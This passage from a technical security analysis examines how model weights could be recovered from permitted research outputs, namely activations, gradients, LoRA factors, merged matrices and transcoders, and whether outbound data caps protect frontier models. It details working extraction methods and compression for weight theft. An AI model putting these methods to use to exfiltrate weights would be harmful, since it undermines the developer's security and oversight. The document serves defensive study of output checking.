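where $\ell$ is the number of neurons. With final outputs alone, the bound is larger by roughly the number of layers. For the ten layers and an $\varepsilon$ of 1%, the formula gives about 2 trillion inputs even with hidden activations. This is no sign that ReLU layers are safe. The bound has to cover every possible ReLU network, including those whose neurons are almost never on, while the regression works for each neuron as soon as it has been on at enough independent positions.

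They consider a stack of attention layers without feed-forward parts or normalisation. For almost every such stack, if the vectors have $d$ entries and no layer has more than $h$ heads, $d(2h + 1) + 1$ sequences determine what every layer computes. With 4,096 entries and 32 heads, this comes to 266,241 sequences of at most 129 vectors each.

An outsider can recover a single layer with one head from only $d + 1$ sequences, provided its value matrix is invertible. The first $d$ sequences contain one vector each and reveal the value matrix, as in the earlier attacks on attention. The last sequence contains $d + 1$ vectors. Its output at each position is a weighted average of vectors that the outsider can now calculate, so the outsider can solve for the attention weights. The logarithms of their ratios then give the score matrix. If a job also released the attention weights, the outsider could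 skip solving for them.

Sarangi and colleagues tested how much hidden activations help in reconstructing three tiny networks. The first was a tanh network with 33 weights. Given enough inputs between −1 and 1, they reconstructed it almost exactly by fitting each layer to its own inputs and outputs, and the copy remained accurate when tested between −3 and 3. Fitting a copy to the final outputs alone left a much larger error. The second was a ReLU network with a sawtooth output, which they could reconstruct only with hidden activations. However, they had chosen a function with unusually many bends, and they trained the copy from random starting weights instead of searching for the bends as the attacks in the previous section do. The third had two attention layers, each with two heads, and used vectors of four numbers. With hidden activations, they copied it exactly from 9 sequences, fewer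 than the 21 in the theorem. With only final outputs, they needed about 31. These tests don't show how rounding would affect the regression at the width of a language model.

### Missing inputs or outputs

The regression needs both sides of a layer. If a job releases only the outputs, the outsider faces the same ambiguity as with logits.

A layer's inputs and outputs can come from different jobs. Suppose one project exports the activations entering a layer for a public text, and a year later another project exports the activations leaving it for the same text. Neither file alone determines the weights, but anyone who has both can run the regression. This resembles a differencing attack on two tables that are each safe alone, except that it exposes a whole layer instead of one person.

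Recovering weights is harder when more layers separate the released activations. Biswas and colleagues point out that numerical outputs do not reduce recovering a deep network to ordinary linear regression, because the layers in between are nonlinear. A linear approximation may still be enough for an outsider who only wants a functional copy. In *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?*, Zhang, Caesar and colleagues (2026) studied models that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from photographs. They removed up to 44% of the layers in the main part of a model and replaced them with linear maps, fitted by least squares to activations from 100 scenes, and accuracy stayed comparable to the full model's. They had searched for the layers that mattered least, so the result does not show that a linear map could replace an arbitrary group of layers.

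The effect of a partial release depends on whether inputs or outputs are withheld. If a job releases all of a layer's inputs but only 100 of its outputs, the outsider can still recover the corresponding 100 rows of the weight matrix exactly. If it releases all the outputs but only 100 of the inputs, the missing inputs act as noise and bias every coefficient.

### Activations that span few directions

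The positions also have to be independent. Suppose the small layer had received the inputs (3, 2), (4, 3) and (5, 4), which lie on a line. The first neuron's outputs would be 5, 6 and 7. The true weights (2, −1) with bias 1 fit these outputs, but so do the weights (1, 0) with bias 2. More inputs on the same line would not show which weights are correct, because both sets give the same output everywhere on it. A copy with the wrong weights would therefore work as long as the model's activations stayed on that line.

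Activations in real models do not seem to be confined this tightly. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) measured 10 million activation vectors from a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. It found that the effective rank, which measures how many directions the variation is spread over, was about 60% of the maximum for attention outputs. It was about 90% for feed-forward outputs and for the residual stream, the running total to which every part of the model adds its output. Most of a transformer's matrices take their input from the residual stream, so the 90% figure matters more for an attacker.

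In other models, the variance is spread less evenly across directions. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations as large as about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In the middle layers of models with such extreme values, one or two directions account for 50% to 90% of the variance, whereas models without them need hundreds of directions. The remaining directions still vary, so the regression would work in exact arithmetic, but their variation may be small compared with the rounding errors.

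### Rounding

Suppose the inputs in the last example were instead (3, 2), (4, 3) and (4, 3.01), which are almost on a line. The first neuron's exact outputs are then 5, 6 and 5.99, and they determine the weights (2, −1). If the job rounds the outputs to one decimal place, 5.99 becomes 6.0 and the regression returns (1, 0), so an error of 0.01 in one output changes each weight by 1.

*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) uses the standard bound for this problem, in which the error in the coefficients is at most the total error in the outputs divided by the smallest singular value of the table of inputs. That singular value measures how much the inputs vary in the direction where they vary least. Biswas and colleagues prove a similar bound for estimating the direction of a neuron's weights from its bends. Their bound gives no guarantee once the total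 measurement error reaches half the smallest positive singular value.

More text reduces the problem, because rounding errors partly cancel. If the outputs have independent errors of typical size $e$, and the inputs vary by about $s$ in some direction, then after $N$ positions the error in the weights along that direction is roughly

$$\frac{e}{s\sqrt{N}}.$$

Suppose the outputs are around 1 and the job releases them in BF16, so $e$ is about 0.002. In a weak direction with $s = 0.01$, 40,000 positions would give an error of about 0.001, while a typical weight in a layer this wide might be around 0.016. The minimum of 4,097 positions therefore applies only to exact numbers, but ten times as many could be enough for a good estimate from rounded ones. Errors in the weakest directions affect the copy's behaviour least, because the activations hardly vary there.

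### Averages

Averaging doesn't protect the weights of a linear map the way it protects people. The three inputs in the first table average (10/3, 8/3), and their outputs before the ReLU average (5, 0). Putting the average input through the layer also gives exactly (5, 0), so a pair of averages gives as useful an equation for the weights as a single position does. An outsider with average inputs and outputs for 4,097 sufficiently different groups of texts could recover the whole 4,096-wide layer, however many texts were in each group.

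This no longer works after the ReLU, where the second neuron's values average 1/3 but the average input would give 0. Averages taken after a nonlinear function are therefore much safer, unless the neurons are active for every input in the group.

### What common interpretability outputs reveal

Researchers who study a model's internal workings seldom need to take away raw activations. The table lists some results that they might export instead, roughly from the least to the most revealing:

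| Output | What it is | Numbers at width 4,096 | What it reveals about the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe score | How far an activation points in a direction linked to some concept | 1 per position | One equation about an activation |
| Mean vector | The average activation over many texts | 4,096 | Nothing exact by itself, but one equation per output if paired with the mean across a linear map |
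| Steering vector | A direction that changes the model's behaviour when added to its activations | 4,096 | Much the same as a mean vector |
| Sparse autoencoder | A dictionary of directions, a few of which together rebuild each activation | 537 million for 65,536 directions | Where the activations lie, but not how a layer transforms them |
| Transcoder | A similar dictionary that imitates a feed-forward part | 537 million for 65,536 features | A functional copy of that part, and rough weights for many of its neurons |
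| Parameter decomposition | The weight matrices written as sums of simple pieces | Enough to rebuild the matrices | The weights themselves |

An export's size is a poor guide to its risk. The sparse autoencoder in the table holds 16 times as many numbers as the activation file that exposes a square layer's weights, but it describes activations at only one place in the model.

A few probe scores are harmless, but if a researcher chooses the directions, 4,096 different probes applied to the same position reveal the whole activation. A steering vector is often the difference between two means, so a pair of steering vectors from the input and output of a linear map also gives exact equations for the map's weights, in which the bias cancels.

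Transcoders deserve more attention because their purpose is to copy part of the model. Each feature of a transcoder reads one direction from the feed-forward part's input and writes another to its output. Researchers test a set of transcoders by putting them in place of the real feed-forward parts:

- In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a language model of 0.6 billion parameters still predicted the same next token 98.7% of the time.
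- In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026), replacing all 12 feed-forward parts of the image model CLIP lowered its accuracy from 74.3% to 72.9%.
- In *DifFRACT* (2026), an image generator with all 32 feed-forward parts replaced kept the composition and placement of objects but lost textures, small objects and sharp edges.

A thief would not get these results from the transcoders alone, because the tests keep the rest of the original model, including its attention layers. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) extends the idea to the changes that reasoning training makes to the feed-forward layers. The adapters for a 32-billion-parameter model closely matched the trained model's accuracy, but they also ran inside a model that kept its other trained weights.

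Transcoders also reveal something about the original weights, because some of their features copy the model's neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the features of 13 openly available transcoders with the neurons of the models they imitate. They counted a feature as a copy if its input and output directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 or 0.7 with the neuron's. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, at a threshold of 0.7, 78% of neurons had at least one matching feature in a transcoder with about 32,000 features, and 93% did in one with about 256,000. A transcoder with a million features did no better. In the late layers of most of the models, these copies accounted for more than half of all feature activity, but they were rare in the early layers.

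Unrelated directions in a space this large would have a similarity close to zero, so the matches are not due to chance. But a similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, too large for the feature to be an accurate estimate of the weights. For gated neurons, the input direction that a feature matches is also only the sum or the difference of two rows of weights. Many neurons have one feature matching the sum and another matching the difference, so an outsider who could work out the relative lengths of the sum and the difference might separate the rows. Such estimates could give an attacker a starting point for fitting the real weights to other released outputs, although Shabalin and Piotrowski did not try this. Features that match no neuron are less useful to an attacker because they vary more between training runs and do not follow the layer's actual computation.

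Parameter decomposition leaves nothing to estimate. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the matrices of a language model with 67 million parameters into pieces that are each the product of a column and a row. The small layer's matrix, for example, is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

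The method looks for pieces of the weights that each do one small part of the model's work, and adds a remainder so that the total equals the original weights. Anyone who receives all the pieces and the remainder can add them up to recover the weights. Releasing only the few pieces behind one behaviour would disclose a small part of the weights, but that part would be almost exact.

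## Recovering weights from gradients and fine-tuned adapters

An outsider has to solve equations to recover weights from released activations, but some gradients contain the weights directly. For a linear model $f(x) = w^\top x$, the gradient with respect to the input is $w$, so one gradient discloses the whole model. A single layer inside a network is just as exposed, since the gradient of the small layer's first activation was the first row of its matrix. A job that returns such a gradient for every output of a linear map returns the whole matrix.

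### Gradients with respect to the input

Researchers more often compute the gradient of a network's final output, for example to see which pixels of a picture affected its classification. This gradient mixes the weights of many neurons. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, showed how to separate them in a network with one hidden layer of $h$ ReLU neurons:

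$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i \max(A_i^\top x,\, 0).$$

Here $A_i$ holds the input weights of neuron $i$, and $w_i$ is its output weight. The gradient is the sum of $w_i A_i$ over the neurons that are on. It stays constant until a neuron switches on or off, when it changes by that neuron's term. Attacks on final outputs use the same changes in slope, but a released gradient gives each slope directly.

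To find the switches, the attacker picks a random line through the space of inputs and compares the gradients at two points on it. If they differ, the attacker repeatedly halves the interval between the points, each time keeping a half in which the gradient changes, until the remaining interval probably contains only one switch. Subtracting the gradients on either side of that switch gives $w_i A_i$, up to its sign. The attacker continues along the line until all $h$ neurons have been found, then uses $2h$ ordinary outputs to determine the signs.

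Milli and colleagues prove that this takes a number of queries proportional to $h \log h$, regardless of the number of inputs $d$. With outputs alone, an attacker needs at least on the order of $dh$ queries, because each output provides one number rather than the $d$ numbers in a gradient. The proof assumes that the neurons' weight vectors are linearly independent, so it doesn't cover hidden layers wider than the input, which the feed-forward parts of language models usually have. Jagielski and colleagues later extracted two-layer networks from outputs alone, so gradients aren't essential for this kind of network.

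For deeper networks, Milli and colleagues trained a functional copy to match the original's gradients as well as its outputs. With a convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits, the copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries. With the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 photographs, the figures were 100 and 10,000. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the queries needed for 75% accuracy only tenfold. Averaging each gradient over many slightly altered versions of the picture, a common way to make gradient-based explanations clearer, gave almost no protection.

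In *SoK*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) review 25 studies that use explanations of a model's behaviour to attack it, including 13 on extraction. They object to calling all such attacks "black-box", since a service can hide its weights and still release gradients that are nearly as useful to an attacker. One method in the review, by Miura and colleagues, copied a CIFAR-10 classifier to 81% accuracy with 2.5 million queries, while a method without gradients needed 20 million. This eightfold reduction is large, but far smaller than the hundredfold reductions on small networks.

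Some forms of training also release input gradients. In split federated learning, a client runs the first layers of a model and a server runs the rest, so the server has to send back gradients for the client to learn from. Li, Rakin and colleagues (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning*, used these gradients to copy the five layers on the server's side of a CIFAR-10 model. The copy was over 90% accurate, less than two percentage points below the original, even though the server answered no prediction queries.

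### Gradients of several outputs at once

A network with several outputs has a gradient for each one, and these gradients form the rows of a matrix called the Jacobian. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that when one neuron switches, the Jacobian changes by a rank-one matrix, the product of a column vector and a row vector.

Suppose that the small layer feeds two outputs. The first is the first activation plus twice the second, as before, and the second output is three times the first activation minus the second. When the second neuron switches on, the Jacobian changes by

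$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 5 & -4 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 6 & -3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The row (1, 1) contains the neuron's input weights, and the column (2, −1) contains the weights that the outputs apply to it. Earlier attacks used only one output, so they found only the row. In deeper networks, the row gives weights directly only for neurons in the first hidden layer, and the column only for those in the last. Abad and colleagues hoped to work backwards from the last layer while another attack worked forwards from the first. They found that the columns leave the biases, the signs and the choice of layer ambiguous, so how to do this remains an open problem.

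The extra rows are now useful because they repeat measurements of the same weights. In tests on networks with 784 inputs and 8 or 32 hidden neurons, combining all the rows reduced the error in a neuron's direction by a factor of 13 to 18 at 32-bit precision. At 16-bit precision, the attack mostly failed on trained networks. Only 1.1% of the attempted crossings were usable, and the typical estimate was about 50 degrees from the true direction.

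Abad and colleagues had no gradients, so they estimated each Jacobian by subtracting the outputs for nearly identical inputs, which magnifies rounding errors. They used 1,570 queries on each neuron after finding the point where it switches. A research job that returned gradients could replace those queries with two Jacobians per neuron, computed without this subtraction. Rounding would then probably matter much less, although Abad and colleagues did not test this case.

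### Gradients with respect to the weights

For a layer $y = Wx + b$, let $\delta$ be the gradient of the training loss with respect to $y$, which is usually called the error signal. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \delta x^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \delta.$$

The weight gradient is therefore the error signal multiplied by the layer's input. In the original small network, whose output is the first activation plus twice the second, the input (3, 4) gives the activations (3, 1) and the output 5. If the correct answer was 4 and the loss is half the squared error, the error at the output is 1. The error signals for the two neurons are 1 and 2, because the output counts the second neuron double. A job that exported all the gradients would release

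$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 4 \\ 6 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

where $v$ is the pair of output weights. Dividing the first row of the first gradient by the first bias gradient gives the input, (3, 4). The last gradient, divided by the output error of 1, gives the activations, (3, 1). The gradients have thus disclosed both sides of the layer, and the least-squares attack on activations applies.

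They also disclose something that activations do not. The error signals in one layer come from those in the next through the transposed weights:

$$\delta^{(\ell)} = \left(W^{(\ell+1)}\right)^\top \delta^{(\ell+1)}$$

for every ReLU neuron that is on, and zero for the others. With both error signals known, this is another set of linear equations about the next layer's weights. In the example, it gives the output weights, 1 and 2, from a single input. Many language models have no biases, in which case the gradient shows the error signal and the input only up to a scale factor. That adds one unknown per position, a small price when each position gives thousands of equations.

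### What averaging over a batch hides

Training normally averages the gradient over a batch of examples, and a job may release only the average:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i x_i^\top.$$

Add a second example to the first, with the input (4, 3), the activations (6, 1), the output 8 and the correct answer 6. Its output error is 2, so its error signals are 2 and 4. The average gradient for $W$ is

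$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 4 \\ 6 & 8 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 6 \\ 16 & 12 \end{pmatrix}\right] = \begin{pmatrix} 5.5 & 5 \\ 11 & 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

An outsider can no longer read either input directly from the average gradient. If a layer is wider than the batch, the average still reveals which directions the inputs span, but not the inputs themselves. For a language model, every position in a text counts as a separate example, so the inputs from one long document can span all 4,096 dimensions of a layer. The span then gives no information about the inputs.

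Averaging protects the examples better than it protects the weights. Doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias while halving its output weights changes nothing about the network's output, as the discussion of equivalent networks showed, so it can't change the loss either. If $w$, $b$ and $v$ are the neuron's input weights, bias and output weights, it follows that

$$w^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} + b\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = v^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial v}.$$

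This holds for each example and therefore for any average. For the first neuron, the averages over the two examples are (5.5, 5) for the input weights, 1.5 for the bias and 7.5 for the output weight. The outsider learns that

$$5.5\,w_1 + 5\,w_2 + 1.5\,b = 7.5\,v,$$

and the true values of 2, −1, 1 and 1 satisfy the equation. Three sufficiently different batches would determine all four numbers up to a common scale, however many examples each batch contained.

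This would take a lot of data for a layer of realistic size. A neuron with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 8,193 unknowns, so an outsider would need 8,192 gradients of the whole feed-forward part, each as large as that part. With gated neurons, the equation covers only two of the three matrices. The equation is exact, but none of the gradient attacks described here uses it, and rounding might make the system hard to solve. In practice, it means that a large batch does not by itself make a weight gradient safe to release.

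### What an adapter's factors reveal

An adapter made by low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, changes a weight matrix $W$ to

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices of width $r$, called the rank. A researcher might ask to take out the factors $B$ and $A$, the merged matrix $W'$, or several merged matrices from one base, and the risks are very different.

The factors alone do not contain the base. The adapter from the beginning, which adds 0.5 to the −1 in the small layer's top row, has

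$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Someone who receives these factors learns that training raised one weight by 0.5, but not what the weight was, because any base matrix is consistent with them. The factors are also far too small to hold a whole base matrix.

The factors do depend on the base, because training computes them from its gradients, and *LoRA as Oracle* raises the question of whether adapters encode essential information about the pretrained model. There is clearer evidence that adapters reveal information about their training data. In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) estimated how many images had been used to fine-tune the image generator Stable Diffusion. Smaller training sets leave larger changes in the weights, so the method compares the singular values of $BA$ with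 those of adapters trained on known numbers of images. For sets of one to six images, the average error was 0.36 images. The comparison adapters must be trained on the same base, so for a secret model a researcher who submits jobs can make them but an outsider can't. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) points out that an adapter's information capacity limits what sharing it can expose about its training data. The same limit must apply to what one adapter can expose about the base.

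Someone can also put part of the base into an adapter on purpose. *LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) does this to protect models that run on phones. It removes the strongest few directions from each base matrix and adds them to the adapter, so the base hardly works without the adapter. Before encryption, the adapter's factors contain the most important part of the base. An output checker who sees only two thin matrices could not easily tell this adapter from an ordinary one, and would need to know how the job made it.

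### What merged matrices reveal

A merged matrix reveals nearly everything about the base matrix, because it has just as many numbers and fine-tuning usually changes each of them only slightly. Anyone who receives all the merged matrices, along with the layers that the adapter didn't change, has a complete working model. If another job has released the factors of the same adapter, they can recover the base matrix exactly by subtracting $BA$ from $W'$.

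Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, showed that several merged matrices are enough even without the factors. Their concern was that a developer might publish several safety-trained versions of a model and so disclose the version from before the safety training. The attack treats each merged matrix as the shared base plus an unknown change of low rank, and works on each layer separately:

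1. Average the merged matrices to get a first estimate of the base.
2. Subtract this estimate from each merged matrix. Use a singular value decomposition to keep only the $r$ strongest directions of each difference, as an estimate of that adapter's change.
3. Subtract each estimated change from its own merged matrix, and average the results to get a better estimate of the base.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates settle.

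The attack works because each additional merged matrix adds far more equations than unknowns. At width 4,096 and rank 16, it adds 128 equations for every unknown.

An attacker who subtracts one merged matrix from another removes the base weights they share, just as subtracting one table from another removes the people counted in both. This leaves the difference between the two adapters, which has a rank no greater than the sum of their ranks. Horwitz and colleagues used such subtractions to work out the rank of every adapter, and got it right in hundreds of combinations. The attacker then goes a step further than with tables, using what is known about the differences to recover the shared base weights.

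The table shows how far a typical weight was from its true value, calculated from the mean squared errors that Horwitz and colleagues report:

| Model | Merged copies | Rank | Error of one merged copy | Error after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer | 5 | 16 | 0.005 | $1 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | 32 | 0.0003 | $1 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| Mistral 7B, trained on example conversations | 12 | 64 | 0.00005 | $6 \times 10^{-9}$ |
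| Mistral 7B, trained on human preferences | 8 | 64 | 0.00001 | $9 \times 10^{-12}$ |

Averaging the copies alone reduced the error by only about half. The Stable Diffusion adapters came from a public marketplace, so the attack works on adapters that were not made for it. It needs no training data and does not run the model. For Mistral, it took less than five minutes on a cluster of ordinary graphics cards.

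Higher ranks make the attack harder. In one test on the Vision Transformer with a fixed number of copies, raising the rank from 16 to 32 increased the typical error from about $2 \times 10^{-7}$ to 0.004, hardly better than the error of a single merged copy. Horwitz and colleagues leave open whether anyone could recover a base model from models in which every weight was fine-tuned, since those changes need not have low rank.

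Ahn and colleagues tested the attack on their own protected models. The attack recovers only what the released copies have in common, so even with many copies it did not find the directions the researchers had removed from the base model. The model's behaviour was easier to restore than its weights. Fine-tuning the damaged image generator on 100,000 examples raised its score on a measure of how well pictures match their captions from 0.118 to 0.231, compared with 0.267 for the original.

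For a secret research model, the serious loss would already occur when an attacker gets the first merged copy. Recovering the exact base model matters mainly if the base can do something the developer trained the released versions not to do.

### Many training runs on one base

A research environment might release the factors of hundreds of adapters without ever releasing a merged matrix. Ordinary adapters come from thousands of training steps, each of which depends on the base weights in a complicated way, and no known method recovers the base weights from the adapters' factors. A researcher who controls the training could make recovery much easier.

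LoRA training usually starts with $B$ at zero and $A$ at random values. If $G$ is the weight gradient of the base matrix and $\eta$ is the step size, then one step of plain gradient descent gives

$$B = -\eta\, G A^\top.$$

An adapter trained for a single step therefore reveals part of the gradient. The gradient in the first example has rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). With a step size of 0.1 and $A = (1, 0)$, the job returns $B = (-0.3, -0.6)$, which reveals the first column of the gradient. With $A = (0, 1)$, it returns $B = (-0.4, -0.8)$, which reveals the second. For a matrix of width 4,096, 256 one-step adapters of rank 16 would reveal the whole gradient, and the equations for weight gradients would then apply.

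Saving an adapter after every step has a similar effect, because the difference between two successive versions is a gradient multiplied by the step size. Both methods are inferred from the training formulas and are not demonstrated attacks on a base model. They would work less well with Adam, a common optimiser, because its first step reveals little more than the sign of each gradient entry.

*VeilTune* (2026) provides direct evidence that repeated training can expose a hidden adapter. It examines protocols that fine-tune a secret adapter on another party's data and reveal some intermediate values during training. The base model, RoBERTa-large, is public. Under a protocol that reveals hidden activations, an attacker who only watched the training built a copy that agreed with the secret adapter on 99.2% of inputs in one task and 99.5% in another. Protocols that reveal only logits gave a passive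 attacker little or nothing, but an attacker who chose the inputs could still recover the adapter. These attacks did not break the protocols' security proofs, because the proofs treated the revealed values as permitted outputs.

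## Whether permitted outputs could add up to a full frontier model

The attacks described so far recovered a layer, a block, an adapter or a small network, whereas a frontier model may have a trillion weights. Whether anyone could recover them all from a facility's outputs depends on how many queries the attack needs, how many numbers have to leave the facility, and how much computation it takes to solve for the weights. An attack can be easy by one of these measures and infeasible by another, yet people often quote only one as the difficulty of the whole attack.

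### When computation is the obstacle

A language model's last layer, for example, rescales the activation to a roughly fixed length just before the final matrix. The rescaled activations therefore lie roughly on a sphere, which the matrix stretches and rotates into an ellipse with thousands of dimensions. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) proposes using this ellipse to identify a model, because an output that lies on it almost certainly came from that model. An outsider who worked out the ellipse would also resolve much of the ambiguity that Carlini and colleagues left in their recovered matrices.

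Five points determine an ellipse in two dimensions. In $d$ dimensions, an ellipsoid has $d(d+3)/2$ unknown coefficients, and each output gives one equation for them. A model with 70 billion weights typically has a width of $d = 8{,}192$, so the outsider needs about 33.6 million outputs. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that these would cost $16.5 million at September 2025 prices for a model priced like GPT-4 Turbo. Getting enough outputs from the smaller gpt-3.5-turbo would cost about $150,000.

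Someone could pay that, but would then have to fit the ellipse. The best method the researchers know takes time proportional to $d^6$, so doubling the width multiplies the time by 64. They timed it on 64 processors for widths of 8 to 256 and extrapolated to thousands of years for the 70-billion-parameter model, though they warned readers to treat such figures with caution. They also can't rule out a faster method, and a problem whose difficulty grows as a power of the width offers far weaker protection than cryptography does. A research job that exported the last activations along with the logits would remove the difficulty altogether, because ordinary regression could then recover the matrix from about 8,200 positions.

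The next table compares this attack with two earlier ones. The first row assumes exact arithmetic, and the last assumes that each query returns the 8,192 log-probabilities the attack needs.

| Attack | Unknowns | Queries | Numbers exported | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on activations, ten layers of width 4,096 | 168 million | 4,097 | 185 million | Minutes on a laptop |
| Extraction of a CIFAR-10 network by Liu and colleagues | 25,000 | Over 900 million | Over 900 million | 20 hours on a desktop |
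| Fitting the ellipse of a 70-billion-parameter model | 33.6 million | 33.6 million | 275 billion | Perhaps thousands of years |

Computational difficulty may also protect the exact weights without protecting a good approximation. In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) consider an interface that lists the possible next tokens in order of probability but hides the probabilities. They prove that finding a matrix that allows a given set of rankings is NP-hard, so an efficient general method probably doesn't exist. When they tried to fit a matrix of only 128 rows and 64 columns by gradient descent, they generally failed with more than 50 rankings. But they also show that full rankings are enough to recover a real model's last layer approximately, and that showing only the top few tokens prevents this.

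### How much has to leave

An attacker cannot recover information that never left the data centre, however much computing power they have. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can steal more than 10 GB of anything, whatever method they use.

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, occupies 2 TB. If a secure research environment exports 100 MB a day, a thief would need 55 years to get that much data out, even if every byte were useful. At 10 GB a day, it would take 200 days.

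However, a thief may not need the weights at full precision. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, roughly a 14-fold reduction. After some further training to restore the model, its accuracy on a broad test of knowledge was only 1.6% lower than before compression. Random weights given the same training scored no better than chance, so the model's knowledge must have survived in the compressed file. Larger models seem to compress even better, and the researchers suggest that 100-fold compression or more may be possible. For the largest model, they measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals but did not test whether the restored model worked.

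| What has to leave | Size | At 100 MB a day | At 10 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | 2 TB | 55 years | 200 days |
| Weights compressed 14-fold | 143 GB | 3.9 years | 14 days |
| Weights compressed 100-fold | 20 GB | 200 days | 2 days |

The times for compressed weights apply to an attacker who can read the weights and compress them before they leave, as a malicious job running beside them could. An outsider working from honest results needs much more output. In the largest blocks that Zheng and colleagues recovered, the attacker received about 65 to 120 numbers for every weight. At that ratio, the outputs for a trillion weights would fill 130 to 240 TB and take 36 to 66 years to leave at 10 GB a day. Activations are far more efficient. In a deep stack of square layers, each layer's output is also the next layer's input, so an outsider needs only slightly more than one number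 per weight, before allowing for rounding.

Ordinary tables and charts are too small to matter much on this scale. A table of results might take up 5 KB, so a 2 TB model is as large as 400 million of them. A facility that released 10,000 tables a year would take 40,000 years to release that much data, or 400 years if the model were compressed 100-fold. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) notes that a cap on outbound data protects a model only if the model is much larger than the outputs people need. Tables easily meet this condition, but large files of activations may not.

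### Small parts of a large model

The bound applies to the whole model, so a small export can still expose part of it. The 67 MB activation file that reveals a layer of width 4,096 would fit within one day's 100 MB allowance. That layer would contain less than 0.002% of the trillion weights, and a thief could do little with it alone. Some layers reveal more than others. Carlini and colleagues point out that the last layer reveals a model's width, which often indicates its total size, and that knowing this layer might help with later attacks.

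Prior knowledge can make a partial recovery much more useful. Suppose a developer made the secret model by fine-tuning an open model with rank-16 adapters. At a width of 4,096, the adapters hold one weight for every 128 in the matrices they change, so the secret part of a trillion-weight model would take up about 16 GB. An unrelated open model helps much less with exact recovery, because separately trained models have different weights and neuron orderings. It may still suggest the architecture, which most of the attacks assume the attacker knows.

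Other parts of a model are hard to reach at all. Many large models use a mixture of experts, in which several smaller networks, the experts, replace each feed-forward part. A router scores the experts for each token and uses only the few with the highest scores. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) gives the layer's output for an activation $h$ as

$$y = \sum_{i \in \mathrm{TopK}} g_i(h)\,E_i(h),$$

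where $E_i$ is an expert, $g_i$ is the router's weight for it, and the sum covers only the chosen experts. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model described in *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), has 47 billion weights but uses only about 13 billion of them for any one token.

An expert that the router never picks has no effect on any output, so the outputs contain no information about its weights. If a layer has 256 experts and the router picks eight per token, all equally often, each expert handles one position in 32. Collecting 4,097 positions for every expert then takes about 131,000 positions of text. For an expert that handles one position in 100,000, it would take about 410 million. The exported file need not grow in proportion, because a job can discard the positions routed to other experts. Rarely used experts therefore mainly increase the number of queries needed.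 They offer less protection if a researcher can write activations into the layer, since the researcher could look for inputs that the router sends to a particular expert.

A thief might choose to leave out the rarest experts, but even a few missing weights can affect many inputs. In one test by Liu and colleagues on a network with 16 neurons per layer, the attack missed 25 of the weights that can affect the output, or fewer than 0.2%, and at least one of those 25 was active on 29% of inputs. They were in shared layers, however, and leaving out a rare expert would affect far fewer inputs.

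### Errors that build up between layers

Even if an outsider recovers every layer, the layers may not work together, because errors can build up during recovery and again when the copy runs.

The first problem is serious for attacks on final outputs, which use each recovered layer to calculate the inputs to the next. In the same 16-neuron network, Liu and colleagues recovered at least 93% of the relevant weights in each deeper layer when they assumed that all earlier layers had been recovered perfectly. When they used the layers they had actually recovered, the share fell to 90% in the sixth layer and 76% in the seventh, where the attack stopped. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) finds that, in attacks using only labels, missing a single neuron in an early layer can cause errors in later layers and make the attack fail.

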